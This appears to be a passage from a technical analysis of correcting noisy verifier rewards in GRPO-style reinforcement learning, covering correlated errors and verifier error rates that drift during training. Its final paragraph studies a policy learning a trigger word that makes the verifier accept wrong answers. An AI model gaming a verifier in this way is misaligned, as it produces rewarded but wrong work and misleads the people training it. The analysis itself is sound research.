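The unbiased reward does not require independent errors within a group. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when errors are dependent, so the average update under Dr. GRPO is still correct if the error rates are correct. The variance estimate Z and S-GRPO's weight, however, both assume independence.

The weight can be far off when noise reverses whole groups, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. The best weight is then 1 − 2ε for every group, and a group with one success is as trustworthy as a balanced one. Rule-based checkers lie somewhere between the two cases. The correlation of 0.53 reported earlier came from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and Xin measured 0.66 on a smaller sample with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

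### Error rates that change during training

Error rates measured before training may change during it. The false positive rate of the verifier described earlier rose from 32% to 83% with stronger models. If it also rejected 20% of right answers throughout, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. A correction based on the first measurement would still double the advantages, even though they would now have the wrong sign on average. Repeating the calibration on the policy's recent responses would reveal the change, but it requires new labels each time. Cai and colleagues' online estimate would miss the change, because it rechecks only rejected answers and so cannot detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

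Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. The corrections would probably fail. In the earlier example of a trigger word that appears in 5% of responses, J starts at 0.95, so the corrected reward for an accepted response is (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1. A wrong answer with the trigger word still gets full credit, so the policy has as much reason to learn the word as it would without the correction.
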